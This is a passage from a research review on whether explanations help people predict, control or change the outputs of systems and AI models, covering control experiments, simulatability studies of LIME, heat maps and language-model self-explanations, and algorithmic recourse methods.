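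Their second experiment partly contradicted them. Buchner and colleagues gave some students a new target in every block, which forced them to explore more of the table, and expected them to answer more questions correctly than students with a fixed target. The students with changing targets did meet more combinations (about 40 against 31), but they answered fewer questions correctly (8.2 against 9.7 out of 24), probably because they had met too many combinations to remember any of them well. Seeing more of a system therefore helps with prediction only if people can remember what they see.

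Buchner and colleagues also simulated a manager who hires 900 workers on every turn and ignores the output. This manager hits the target on 10.3 of 30 turns on average, while the students managed about 9 in their second block. Five of the 38 students described a rule like this when asked how they had done the task. So a person can know almost nothing about how the factory works, and be unable to answer questions about it, yet still run it about as well as the average student.

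Other managers seem to remember particular moves that worked. Dienes and Fahey gave their volunteers each of the 12 output levels in random order and asked how many workers would bring the factory to the target. The volunteers scored 26% on levels they had seen in training and 7% on levels they hadn't. Their success on a level didn't depend on whether they recognised it, so the memory they relied on may still be unconscious. Buchner and colleagues don't rule this out, since they argue only that the negative correlations don't prove it.

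A manager with a single target can reach it with only a list of moves that worked, whether or not these memories are conscious. The list gives her little basis for predicting the result of a different move.

### Giving both groups the same evidence

People who control the sugar factory also choose what they see of it, so a fair comparison of prediction and control has to give both groups the same evidence. Osman and Speekenbrink (2012), in *Prediction and Control in a Dynamic Environment*, did this by pairing learners.

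The learner plays a medical researcher who injects a patient with three hormones, each in a dose from 0 to 100, to bring the level of a brain chemical to a safe value. One hormone raises the level, one lowers it, and the third does nothing:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + 0.65x_1 - 0.65x_2 + e_t$$

Here *y* is the level, *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the doses of the two hormones that affect it, and *e* is random noise. The level starts at 178 and the target is 62. Without noise, a full dose of the second hormone brings the level down to 113, and a further dose of 78 brings it to about 62.

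Half of the 60 students in the first study were controllers, who chose the doses for 40 turns. Each of the others, the predictors, saw the doses that one controller had chosen, predicted the resulting level on every turn, and then saw the actual level. Everyone then controlled the system for 20 turns with the original target and 20 with a new one.

The second study repeated this with 30 students, or 28 according to the abstract. This time, both groups also answered a set of questions after each of the two control tests. They predicted the level from the doses or worked out a missing dose, without feedback.

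| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Study 1, control with the original target | Controllers better in the first 10 turns, no difference in the last 10 |
| Study 1, control with a new target | No difference |
| Study 2, both control tests | No significant difference |
| Study 2, both sets of prediction questions | No significant difference |

Osman and Speekenbrink conclude that controllers had an overall advantage, but the groups differed significantly at test only in the first ten turns of the first study. They also conclude that learning to predict is enough for accurate control, since the predictors caught up after those ten turns.

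Their data give some reason to doubt this. After forty turns of prediction, the predictors did no better in their first ten turns of control than the controllers had done in their first ten turns of training. The controllers in the first study had also improved after their first ten turns and then made no significant further progress. The predictors may therefore have learned to control the system from scratch, as quickly as the controllers had.

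There is better evidence that control helps with prediction. The controllers in the second study had never practised prediction, yet they predicted the level about as accurately as the predictors had during training. Usher, Tsetsos and colleagues (2014) summarise the result as transfer from control to prediction but not from prediction to control. Their summary appears in *Dynamics of Decision Making*, a collection that includes the paper.

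That summary is a little too simple. The predictors had also controlled the system for 20 turns before they answered the first prediction questions, so the two groups were no longer so different. The second study had only about 15 people in each group, so it could have missed a moderate difference. *Prediction vs. Control* (Osman and Speekenbrink, 2009), an earlier conference report on experiments with the same design, reports that the predictors were more accurate than the controllers on questions about how the inputs affect the outcome.

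Osman and Speekenbrink suggest that both tasks require knowing how the doses affect the level, but that a controller has to do more than compare the level she expected with the level she got, as a predictor does. She also has to compare the expected level with the target and choose doses that will close the gap. This takes practice, even for someone who already knows what each hormone does.

A larger experiment found a similar asymmetry. In *Prediction, Explanation, and Control*, Tikhonov and DeDeo (2023) built a chatbot with four possible messages, all emoji. It chooses its next message based on its last one and the user's reply, sometimes partly at random. They trained each of 210 people, with feedback, on one of three tasks: predicting the chatbot's next message, choosing a reply that would bring about a given message, or saying which earlier reply had caused a message. Each person then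 did the other two tasks without feedback.

People who had learned to control the chatbot could also predict it and identify causes. People who had learned to predict it showed some ability to control it, although according to the abstract, prediction training did not transfer at all. Training in identifying causes transferred least, and only when people could see the whole exchange.

Tikhonov and DeDeo excluded 25 people who never reached 65% accuracy in training. Only one was learning control, so the exclusions removed weak learners mainly from the other two groups and can't explain why control training did best. But unlike in the hormone experiments, the groups in this experiment didn't get the same evidence, because each practised on different questions. Control training may have done best because control questions with feedback taught people more about the chatbot.

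Operating a system doesn't always teach people more about it, either. *Causal Structure Learning in Continuous Systems* cites work by Vollmeyer and colleagues showing that people who pursue a narrow goal in a new system learn less about its overall structure and are less likely to use systematic strategies, such as changing one thing at a time. This fits the sugar factory, where a manager who keeps hitting one target has no reason to try anything else. How much people learn by practising control probably depends on how much of the system they have to explore to reach their goal.

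### When somebody explains the system

In the experiments described so far, people had to work out the system for themselves, so the results show what people learn from predicting or operating it, but not what they would learn from an explanation. Someone who knew the sugar factory's equation could both answer the questionnaire and choose the right workforce.

The systems are also harder to control than many AI models in one respect, because each output depends on the previous one. A bank's model evaluates each application separately, so an applicant doesn't have to account for how one decision affects the next.

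Dienes and Fahey describe an experiment by Stanley, Mathews and colleagues (1989), who asked people learning to control a system to give complete instructions for it after every ten turns, then had new people follow transcripts of those instructions. The instructions helped the new people only if the learner gave them at least 40 turns after his or her own performance had improved. People apparently learned to control the system well before they could tell anyone else how.

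Stanley and colleagues also found that a simple rule for choosing the next move improved control. Buchner and colleagues add that such a rule can work even if it has nothing to do with how the system is built. One such rule is "Always hire about 900 workers", which would be of little help in answering the questionnaire.

Instructions about how to learn may matter too. Berry found in 1991 that people who had operated a system later controlled it better than people who had only watched, while Osman found no difference in 2008. Osman and Speekenbrink attribute the disagreement to the experimenters' instructions. Osman had encouraged everyone to form and test hypotheses, and Berry had told people not to.

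*The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* (Kieras and Bovair, 1984) reports the most direct test of an explanation. Two groups learned procedures for operating an unfamiliar control panel. One learned them by rote, while the other had the same training after studying an explanation of how the device worked inside. The group with the explanation learned the procedures faster, remembered them more accurately and carried them out more quickly. They were also much more likely to find shortcuts when a procedure was inefficient. In a second experiment, people with the explanation could work out the procedures for themselves much more easily.

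Kieras and Bovair then tested which parts of the explanation mattered. The useful part was the information about how the device's specific components and controls connect. Descriptions of the components, general principles and motivational material didn't make the difference. The researchers concluded that an explanation helps someone operate a device if she can infer from it exactly what to do next.

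By that standard, telling a loan applicant that the bank values financial stability would be like giving her a general principle. A rule that the bank approves anyone with two of three named advantages would let her work out what to change and let a clerk predict the decision. But Kieras and Bovair measured only how well people operated the device. The general principles that didn't help people operate it might still have helped them predict roughly what it would do.

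## Which explanations help people predict a model's outputs?

People can predict a model's outputs correctly without learning anything from its explanations. A bank clerk may know which applicants are likely to repay and assume that the model's predictions will match his own, or he may have noticed a pattern in its past decisions. To find out whether an explanation helped, researchers have to rule out these other causes of correct predictions. Hase and Bansal did so with four precautions that no earlier experiment had combined.

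### How to build a fair test

The first precaution was to test people on cases other than the ones explained, so that no explanation could reveal the output they had to predict. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) imagine an explanation that only encodes the model's output. People who could see it during the test would get every answer right but would be no better at predicting the next case without it.

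Leaks are harder to prevent when a model writes its explanations in ordinary sentences. If it writes that a reviewer enjoyed the film, anyone can infer that it classified the review as positive. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) describes a remedy, leakage-adjusted simulatability, in which researchers separate the explanations that leak the output from those that don't, score each group, and average the two scores. This correction can fail if most explanations leak, because half of the final score then depends on the few that don't.

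*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains one model to predict another's outputs. The explanations contain only parts of the input, to avoid leaking the output, but the choice of parts can still leak it. If a review contains both praise and complaints and the explanation lists only the complaints, the output was probably negative.

The second precaution was to measure how well people predicted before they saw any explanations, because people learn something from examples alone. With only examples, Hase and Bansal's participants correctly predicted 63% of a model's outputs for film reviews and 71% for records of people's incomes. Random guessing would have scored 50%.

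They also balanced the test cases between the model's right and wrong answers. Their film-review model was normally right 81% of the time, so on an ordinary sample, someone who could always tell praise from criticism would predict 81% of its outputs while knowing nothing about the model. On the balanced sample, she would predict 50%.

Finally, people had to answer every question. If they could skip the hard ones, an explanation that covers only one case in ten could look perfect, because people would answer only when it applied.

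In the counterfactual version of the test, participants saw up to 32 inputs, each with the correct answer, the model's output and an edited copy, and predicted the output for the edited copy. They then repeated the task with explanations of the model's outputs for the original inputs. Half of the edits changed the model's output, so nobody could do well by assuming that it would stay the same.

Colin and colleagues object that everyone in these tests worked first without explanations and then with them, so they might have improved through practice alone. In their own experiments, each person took part in only one condition. They also gave one group pictures that looked like explanations but had nothing to do with the model, to check whether having something extra to look at made people try harder.

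### Text and tables

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The students saw one of five kinds of explanation:

- LIME listed five words or features with their weights.
- Anchor gave a short rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the output was very likely to stay the same. This is an approximate version of a sufficient reason.
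- Decision Boundary showed a series of small edits that ended in a different output, which makes it a counterfactual explanation with the steps filled in.
- Prototype showed the most similar case known to the model and the features that mattered for the comparison. It was a separate model, built to classify by similarity.
- Composite combined all four.

The table shows how many percentage points people's accuracy changed after they saw the explanations. Each answer counts once under a type of data and once under a type of test.

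| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Of these changes, only LIME's on income records and Prototype's in counterfactual simulation were statistically significant. The margins of error were around ten points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect. A significant result could also be due to chance, because we would expect about one of the 20 comparisons to reach significance even if none of the explanations helped.

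If LIME does work better on tables than on text, a likely reason is that every record in a table has the same features. Someone who learns from one person's record that education counts towards a prediction of high income can use this for the next person, but a film review mostly contains words that were not in the last one.

One success shows how a list of weights can support a prediction. The model had classified "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. People had to predict whether the output would change for an edited copy that began "Mostly just bothers". LIME gave large positive weights to "funny" and "moment", which were both still in the edited copy. It gave a small negative weight to "sucks", whose replacement had much the same meaning. Three of six answers were correct before people saw the LIME or Prototype explanation, and five of six were correct afterwards.

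In another case, the model classified "a bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The edited copy replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the model classified it as negative. Anchor's rule was that the output would stay positive as long as the review contained "bittersweet", so it gave no basis for a prediction once that word was removed. LIME listed the three changed words but gave them tiny weights, which suggested that changing them wouldn't matter. After seeing an explanation, people got only 7 of 13 answers right. Hase and Bansal conclude that better explanations will have to distinguish what is enough for an output from what the output depends on.

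The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed them why the system "thought what it did". The ratings did not predict who would answer correctly. For film reviews, the difference in accuracy between a rating of 4 and a rating of 5 was somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points, and the range for income records was almost the same, so a small relationship is possible. But Composite was among the best-rated explanations on both kinds of data without clearly improving predictions, so asking people which explanation they like is a poor way to choose one.

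### Images

Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the answers of 723. They tested six methods that produce heat maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that count most towards the model's output. In each of three rounds, each person studied five pictures and the model's outputs for them, with or without heat maps, and then predicted its outputs for seven new pictures shown without heat maps.

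There were three tasks. In one, a model told huskies from wolves by looking at the background, for instance at whether there was snow, and the test included many pictures on which this led it astray. In another, a model sorted leaves from two plant families that untrained people can't tell apart by shape. In the third, a model often confused two kinds of fox. Averaging the reported scores over the three rounds gives these results:

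| Task | No explanation | Best heat-map method |
|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 62% | 82% |
| Leaves | 75% | 85% |
| Foxes | 60% | 60% |

The best method also changed with the task. Saliency came first on leaves but was one of the two weakest methods on huskies and wolves, where Grad-CAM came first. The unrelated pictures gave no comparable benefit on any task, so the gains probably came from information about the model rather than extra effort.

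The researchers considered three possible reasons why the heat maps failed on foxes. Two of them, low faithfulness and visual complexity, didn't account for the failure. The researchers measured each method's faithfulness by removing the parts of a picture it highlighted and recording how far the model's score fell. More faithful methods were not more useful, and some of the most faithful were among the least useful.

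The third reason fitted better. A heat map shows where to look but not what to look for. When it highlights the snow behind a wolf, a person can look for snow in the next picture. When it highlights a fox's ears, they still don't know whether the model uses the ears' shape, width or something else, and both kinds of fox have ears. Colin and colleagues used software to estimate how alike the highlighted areas of the two classes looked, and found that heat maps helped less when those areas looked more alike. This is only suggestive, because the comparison covers just three tasks, which also differed in other ways.

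Highlighted words in text present a similar problem. *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025) reports interviews with people about a model that detects fake reviews. People who saw only the words the model relied on either ignored them or made up reasons for them that had no basis in the model's behaviour. When also shown descriptions of language patterns that might lie behind the words, eight participants started to reason about patterns instead of single words.

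### Reading too much into an explanation

People also draw conclusions about things that an explanation leaves out. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues showed 200 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, four explanations of simple models that predict the risk of a disease. The explanations were a bar chart of each feature's overall importance, a map of how the prediction for one patient changed as two features varied, a counterfactual explanation, and the model itself, written as an equation or a decision tree.

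For each explanation, people judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. With the bar chart, for example, people judged whether raising a patient's body mass index and insulin would raise the predicted risk. The chart showed how much each feature mattered but not in which direction, so the correct answer was "cannot infer".

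When the explanation contained the answer, 85% of people got it right with the map, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the model itself. When it didn't, only 39% recognised that they couldn't tell, even with the counterfactual, which was the best of the four. Picking one of the three answers at random would have scored 33%. People who wrongly thought they could tell were more confident than those who knew they couldn't.

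This test mainly measured comprehension rather than simulation. The map did well partly because people could read the answers to "what if" questions directly from it, which Hase and Bansal would count as a leak. But the mistake about the bar chart would matter in a simulation test, because someone who assumes that an important feature raises the risk will predict the wrong output whenever that feature lowers it. A patient who makes the same assumption may change the feature in the wrong direction.

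### Language models that explain themselves

A language model can state a general reason in words, which can tell a reader what to look for in an input as well as where to look. The reader still has to check whether the model's other answers follow that reason. In an example from *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, GPT-4 was asked whether it is hard to get a BLT sandwich in Casablanca. It answered yes, because Morocco is mostly Muslim and people there don't often eat pork. A reader would expect it to give the same answer about pork belly, but it answered no.

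The researchers used language models to write ten follow-up questions for each explanation. Readers then judged which answer the explanation implied for each question, if it implied any. Let $C^*$ be the set of follow-ups for which it did, $h(x')$ the answer that the reader inferred for a follow-up $x'$, and $o(x')$ the model's actual answer. Precision is the share of these inferences that were correct:

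$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}\big[h(x') = o(x')\big]$$

If an explanation implies answers to six of the ten follow-ups, and the model gives five of those answers, its precision is 5/6, or 83%. Generality is one minus the average similarity $\alpha$ between two of the six questions, measured for example by the words they share:

$$\text{generality} = 1 - \frac{1}{|C^*|(|C^*|-1)}\sum_{x' \neq x''} \alpha(x', x'')$$

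People were the judges for general-knowledge questions like the one about Casablanca. Precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5's explanations and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4's. In a second task, the models chose the better of two replies to a post, GPT-4 was the judge, and precision ranged from 85% to 93%. Precision was almost unrelated to how wide a range of questions an explanation applied to, and it was unrelated to how convincing people found the explanation.

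The study had no baseline without explanations, so its precision of around 80% on yes/no questions doesn't show how much the explanations helped. The models had answered 76% of the original questions correctly. If the follow-ups were about as hard, someone who knew the facts could have predicted nearly as many answers without the explanations. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) treats this as a general weakness of simulation tests, because it is hard to ensure that people use the explanation and not their own knowledge.

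However, readers did pay attention to the explanations. When a model had to defend the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83% to 38%. A bad explanation can therefore seriously mislead people, but we can't infer from this how much a normal one helps them.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) added the missing baseline, which is how well people predict without an explanation. Twenty-eight volunteers saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. They then predicted again after reading GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or roughly 15 more correct answers out of 700. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

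The abstract calls this a consistent improvement, which is too strong for the human results. A gain of two points among 28 people could be due to chance, or to practice, since the explanations always came second. The effect also depended on the type of follow-up. Accuracy rose by six points when the follow-up added relevant facts to the original question, and fell by two when GPT-3.5 wrote the follow-up freely.

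Hong and Roth also used two language models as judges, which appeared to benefit far more from explanations. Accuracy rose by about 31 points on average for the weaker judge and about 15 for the stronger one. But the model judges could apparently decline to answer for lack of information. On one set of yes/no questions, the weaker judge scored only 40.5% without explanations. This is below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that unanswered questions counted as wrong. Some of its gain may therefore have come from answering more often. On the questions that people had also answered, the model judge agreed with them only about 60% of the time.

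*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that tested explanations from 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models made yes/no decisions about descriptions of people, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to leave. The judges were five language models, some of them among the 18. They predicted each model's decision about a second person in the same dataset who differed from the first in no more than two features. Using real records avoided the odd cases that random edits produce.

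A judge that is already right 90% of the time has little room to improve, so the researchers divided the gain by the largest gain possible:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the judges have gained 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30%. Every model's explanations helped, with normalised gains of 11% to 37% and ordinary gains of 4 to 11 points. By task, the normalised gain was largest for predictions of diabetes, at 43%, and smallest for moral dilemmas, at 6%.

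In one such dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car would go straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose straight on and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. All five judges made the wrong prediction for 6% to 9% of the larger models' explanations and for up to 15% of the smallest models'.

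Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell only slightly, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and from 30.2% to 28.0% for the Claude models. They take the difference as evidence that models have information about themselves that outsiders can't observe. But roughly nine-tenths of the benefit remained when the explanation came from a model with no access to the first one's workings. Most of the benefit must therefore come from setting out considerations that any capable model would identify as relevant, rather than from reporting what happened inside the first model. That may be enough for someone who only wants a prediction, but an engineer who wants to repair the model can't assume that such an explanation describes the part she has to change.

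*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared models' own explanations with feature attributions put into words. Three small language models answered questions about encyclopedia passages, and another model, GPT-5-mini, predicted their answers to a second question about the same passage, with no human participants. The table gives the lowest and highest gains in exactly correct predictions across the three models, in percentage points.

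| Explanation | Gain |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 18 to 24 |
| The most influential sentence in the passage | 10 to 17 |
| The most influential sentence and its key words | 8 to 9 |
| A justification written after the answer | 3 to 4 |
| The same kind of evidence, rewritten more fluently by a language model | 2 |
| The most influential word | −1 to 1 |

Neither of the earlier studies of general-knowledge questions found a clear difference between reasoning written before an answer and a justification written after it. The reasoning may have done so well here because both questions were about the same passage. In one case, the second question was when the "Office of Eastern Medicine" was founded. The model had already written in its reasoning that the passage didn't mention any such office, so the judge could tell the model would decline to answer. This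 is a kind of leak, because reasoning about a passage often includes facts that answer other questions about it.

Hong and Roth tested how much of the gain was specific to the model. One model's reasoning improved predictions of that model's own answers by 24 points and predictions of the other models' answers by 18. They conclude that most of the useful information was about the task, as the swapped explanations also suggested.

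All these tests used short answers. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* extended the method to longer ones and found that explanations helped people predict a model's news summaries but left much room for improvement with its medical suggestions. The researchers suspect that the test suits skill-based tasks better than knowledge-based ones. If a model explains how it chooses what to include in a summary, a reader can apply that to another article, but a reason for one piece of medical advice may depend on facts that don't apply to other questions.

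### Can people follow a model's reasoning?

Many recent language models write out long reasoning before they answer. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which steps in such a text affect later ones. They deleted one sentence at a time from DeepSeek-R1's and Qwen-3's reasoning about school maths problems, then had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, it depended on the deleted one.

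Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions. For each question, they read a model's reasoning up to a certain sentence and chose which of four earlier sentences that sentence depended on. They also saw how it would have begun if the correct earlier sentence had been removed. On average they chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, and nobody reached 50%. Experience with AI and a scientific background made no difference. On questions where at least half of the participants agreed, their shared choice was right 40% of the time. People did better on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 (38%) than on reasoning from Qwen-3 (21%).

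One problem was about James, who runs 60-metre sprints. The later sentence stated that each sprint is 60 metres. The right answer was the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without it the model moved on to something else. A reader would naturally choose the earlier sentence that gave the distance, but deleting that sentence made no difference, presumably because the model could still read the distance in the problem.

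This example also suggests that the method can miss information the model uses. If the information appears in two places, deleting it from one has no effect. The test is therefore more likely to count a sentence as important if it steers what the model writes next than if it states a fact. People also weren't asked to predict the model's final answer, which they could often do by reading the end of the reasoning. But they could hardly tell which sentences matter, which anyone who wants to change the answer by editing the reasoning needs to know.

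### What the helpful explanations contained

The volunteers who predicted GPT-4's answers also wrote down how they made each guess, and their notes help show what made an explanation useful. They predicted well when GPT-4 had stated a criterion that they could apply to the follow-up question. In one case, GPT-4 had mentioned programmes that provide free or cheap school lunches to eligible pupils. One volunteer inferred that only some pupils are guaranteed lunch and used this to predict the next answer.

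Other explanations that helped gave people something to check in a new case. A weight for education applies to every income record, and anyone can look for snow in a photograph. A whole sentence from a passage includes context that a single word lacks. A highlighted ear or an isolated word shows people the evidence but not the rule for using it.

The criterion also has to cover what differs in the new case. One participant read an explanation that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737 "if all conditions align", but couldn't tell what GPT-4 would answer when the follow-up changed the conditions. The rule about "bittersweet" failed for the same reason. A vivid detail can also draw people away from a correct guess. After reading a comparison between postal workers and more dangerous jobs, one participant wrongly predicted that GPT-4 would consider police work dangerous.

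## Which explanations help people change a decision or fix a model?

To change a model's output, a person has to know what they can alter, which way the output will move, and what else will change as a result. Counterfactual explanations seem closest to providing this, because they specify a change and its result. But for a rejected loan applicant, they only describe a slightly different applicant whom the bank would have approved, and don't explain how the real applicant could make those changes.

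### From a counterfactual explanation to advice

*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) gives an example of how this can go wrong. A woman earns $75,000 a year and has $25,000 in the bank. The model adds her salary to five times her balance and approves the loan if the total reaches $225,000. Her total is $200,000, so the model rejects her. It would have approved her with a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000, and a counterfactual explanation would name one of these.

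Now suppose that people like her save 30% of their salary. A raise then increases her balance too, so each extra dollar of salary adds 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5 dollars to the total. She needs a raise of only $10,000, which takes her salary to $85,000 and her balance to $28,000:

$$85{,}000 + 5 \times 28{,}000 = 225{,}000$$

If she had aimed for the $100,000 salary in the explanation, she would have sought a raise two and a half times larger than necessary.

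Side effects can also cancel the benefit. In another of Karimi and colleagues' examples, a farming team wants a better rice harvest, and a counterfactual explanation suggests moving the field uphill. But the temperature drops by about 1°C for every 100 metres of elevation, so the predicted harvest may not improve.

The difference between the two approaches is easy to see in symbols. Earlier methods look for the cheapest set of changes δ to an application *x* that gets an approval from the model *h*:

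$$\text{minimise } \mathrm{cost}(\delta) \quad \text{such that} \quad h(x + \delta) = \text{approve}$$

Karimi and colleagues look for the cheapest action *a*, and test the application $x_a$ that the person would have after the action had affected everything that depends on it:

$$\text{minimise } \mathrm{cost}(a) \quad \text{such that} \quad h(x_a) = \text{approve}$$

The program works out $x_a$ in three steps. It first calculates what is particular to this person, such as our applicant having $2,500 more in the bank than 30% of her salary. It then makes the change, and finally recalculates the features that the change affects, keeping her extra $2,500. Karimi and colleagues prove that if the features named in a counterfactual affect other features, changing only the named ones isn't guaranteed to produce the application the counterfactual describes.

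The approach also distinguishes features a person can act on from features she can change only indirectly. A person can't set her credit score directly, but it may rise if she saves more. If a counterfactual explanation lists only a higher score as the change she needs, she can't learn from it what to do.

They tried the method on German credit data. For a 32-year-old man whom the model had classed as a risky borrower, the nearest counterfactual was being six years older. The easiest action was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period by two months. Across 50 refused people, actions based on counterfactuals took on average 39% more effort than the easiest ones with one type of model and 65% more with another.

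These figures are sums of how far each feature moves relative to its range, so they don't measure how hard the changes would be to make. The comparison also assumes that the researchers' causal diagram is correct. A bank would have to know, for example, that a raise leads to savings, not just that high earners tend to have them.

### Approval without improvement

An action can change a model's prediction without changing the outcome being predicted. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, imagine a hospital that uses a model to keep out visitors who probably have Covid. Because the model uses symptoms as evidence of infection, a visitor could get in by taking cough drops, but she would be just as infectious. Getting vaccinated would lower both her actual risk of infection and the model's estimate of it.

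König and colleagues call the first result acceptance and the second improvement. Their method recommends the action that takes the least effort while making a person likely enough to meet the real standard. That action always changes a cause of the outcome, not just a symptom. In simulations, they compared the method with counterfactual explanations and with Karimi and colleagues' method, running each dataset ten times with 200 people.

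In three of the four datasets, where people could easily alter a symptom of the outcome, almost nobody who followed either of the older kinds of advice improved. In one of these, about hiring programmers, both older methods only ever recommended polishing the applicant's profile on GitHub, a website where programmers publish code. The new method recommended getting a degree or work experience, which takes more effort, so an applicant who only wants an interview might reasonably prefer to polish the profile.

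But the easier route is less likely to last. When the researchers trained other models to similar accuracy on the same data, those models were unlikely to accept people who had followed the older advice. People who had really improved did almost as well with the new models as with the original. A company could promise to honour its advice anyway, but König and colleagues point out that this would commit it to wrong decisions.

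Improvement also gives some assurance of acceptance. Suppose an action gives people a probability γ of becoming qualified, and the model's estimates for them average γ. It accepts everyone whose estimate is above a threshold *t*. If it accepts a share η of them, their estimates can be at most 1, and the estimates of the others can be at most *t*. So γ is at most η + (1 − η)*t*, which gives

$$\eta \ge \frac{\gamma - t}{1 - t}$$

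With a 95% chance of becoming qualified and a threshold of 50%, the chance of acceptance is at least 90%.

Advice can also stop working because too many people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) returns to the example of the programmers. Suppose that 80 of the 100 applicants with busy GitHub profiles are qualified, so a model that invites anyone with at least a 50% chance of being qualified invites them all. The company then advises rejected applicants to be more active on GitHub, and 100 unqualified people install a tool that publishes trivial changes every day. Only 80 of the 200 applicants with busy profiles are now qualified, so when the company retrains its model, the model learns to reject them all, including those who followed the advice. Advice to get a master's degree would be more likely to keep working, because studying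 for one teaches people to program.

König and colleagues prove that advice still works after retraining if, given an applicant's new features, knowing which action she took doesn't help predict whether she is qualified. Changing a symptom can violate this condition, and so can choosing the action based on symptoms. In their simulations, counterfactual explanations and Karimi and colleagues' method often failed after retraining, while the improvement-focused method kept working in a wide range of cases.

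Someone who thinks a decision is unjust needs different information. In an example from the 2022 paper, a model estimates a high Covid risk for a man because people from his country happened to get a less effective vaccine. Advising him to get vaccinated would hide the role of his country. He needs to know that the estimate would have been lower if he came from another country, even though he can't act on that by moving. König and colleagues conclude that explanations for contesting a decision should follow the model closely and completely, while advice should cover only part of the model and follow the real causes. So two people who want to reverse a decision may need different explanations.

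### What happened when people used the advice

*Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) counts more than 350 algorithms for generating counterfactuals since Wachter and colleagues' 2017 paper. Tests with people are much rarer. A 2021 review by Keane and colleagues, cited in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), found that 21% of studies had tested a specific method on users and 7% had compared methods.

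A common assumption is that counterfactuals should be plausible, meaning that they resemble real cases. *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) tested this with a game in which 100 people recruited online looked after a pack of aliens. On each turn, a player chose how much of each of five plants to feed the pack, which then grew or shrank. The second plant made it grow, but only when combined with one or two of the fourth plant or at least four of the fifth. Players weren't told this rule.

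After every second turn, the game showed each player the meal she had chosen and one that would have worked better. For one group, the better meal was the closest one to the player's choice that a model predicted would give a better result. The other group saw only meals that appeared in the model's training data. Kuhl and colleagues expected the second group to do better, because these meals would teach players what the data looked like. Instead, the group that saw the closest meals did better, although the two groups rated their explanations about equally.

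The researchers suggest that players find a small change to their own choice more plausible than a typical meal. A small change may also make it easier to see what made the difference. But the players could freely feed the aliens any combination. An applicant may be unable to use the nearest counterfactual if it is a combination that hardly exists, such as a highly paid job with very short hours.

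Upadhyay and colleagues tested people on a task closer to recourse. Participants acted as career counsellors for students a company had rejected for an internship. Each participant read the rejection letter, which included an explanation, and chose courses for the student to take before reapplying. The plan had to get the student accepted in as few semesters as possible. Participants also had a timetable showing when each course ran, information that neither the model nor the explanation took into account.

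In the first experiment, some letters contained a counterfactual and others listed the features that counted most in the decision. These lists, called reason codes, are the "principal reasons" that US lenders give. The two kinds of letter got about the same number of students accepted, although the researchers had expected counterfactuals to do better. When the timetable made the counterfactual's courses slow to complete, participants who saw the counterfactual chose plans that got students accepted later than the plans chosen by participants who saw reason codes.

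Two further experiments tested possible improvements on reason codes. Adding numbers to show how much each feature counted made no significant difference. Giving two counterfactuals instead of one got more students accepted than reason codes did, but students were still accepted later than with reason codes when the timetable was unfavourable.

The participants' comments suggest why. Those who saw counterfactuals mostly focused on getting the student accepted, while those who saw features more often considered both acceptance and speed. A counterfactual gives one plan without showing others that might suit the student better. Upadhyay and colleagues give the example of a bank that tells a mother to earn $10,000 more when she can't work extra shifts because of childcare. She might have been able to use less of her credit limit instead, by paying for some purchases with a debit card.

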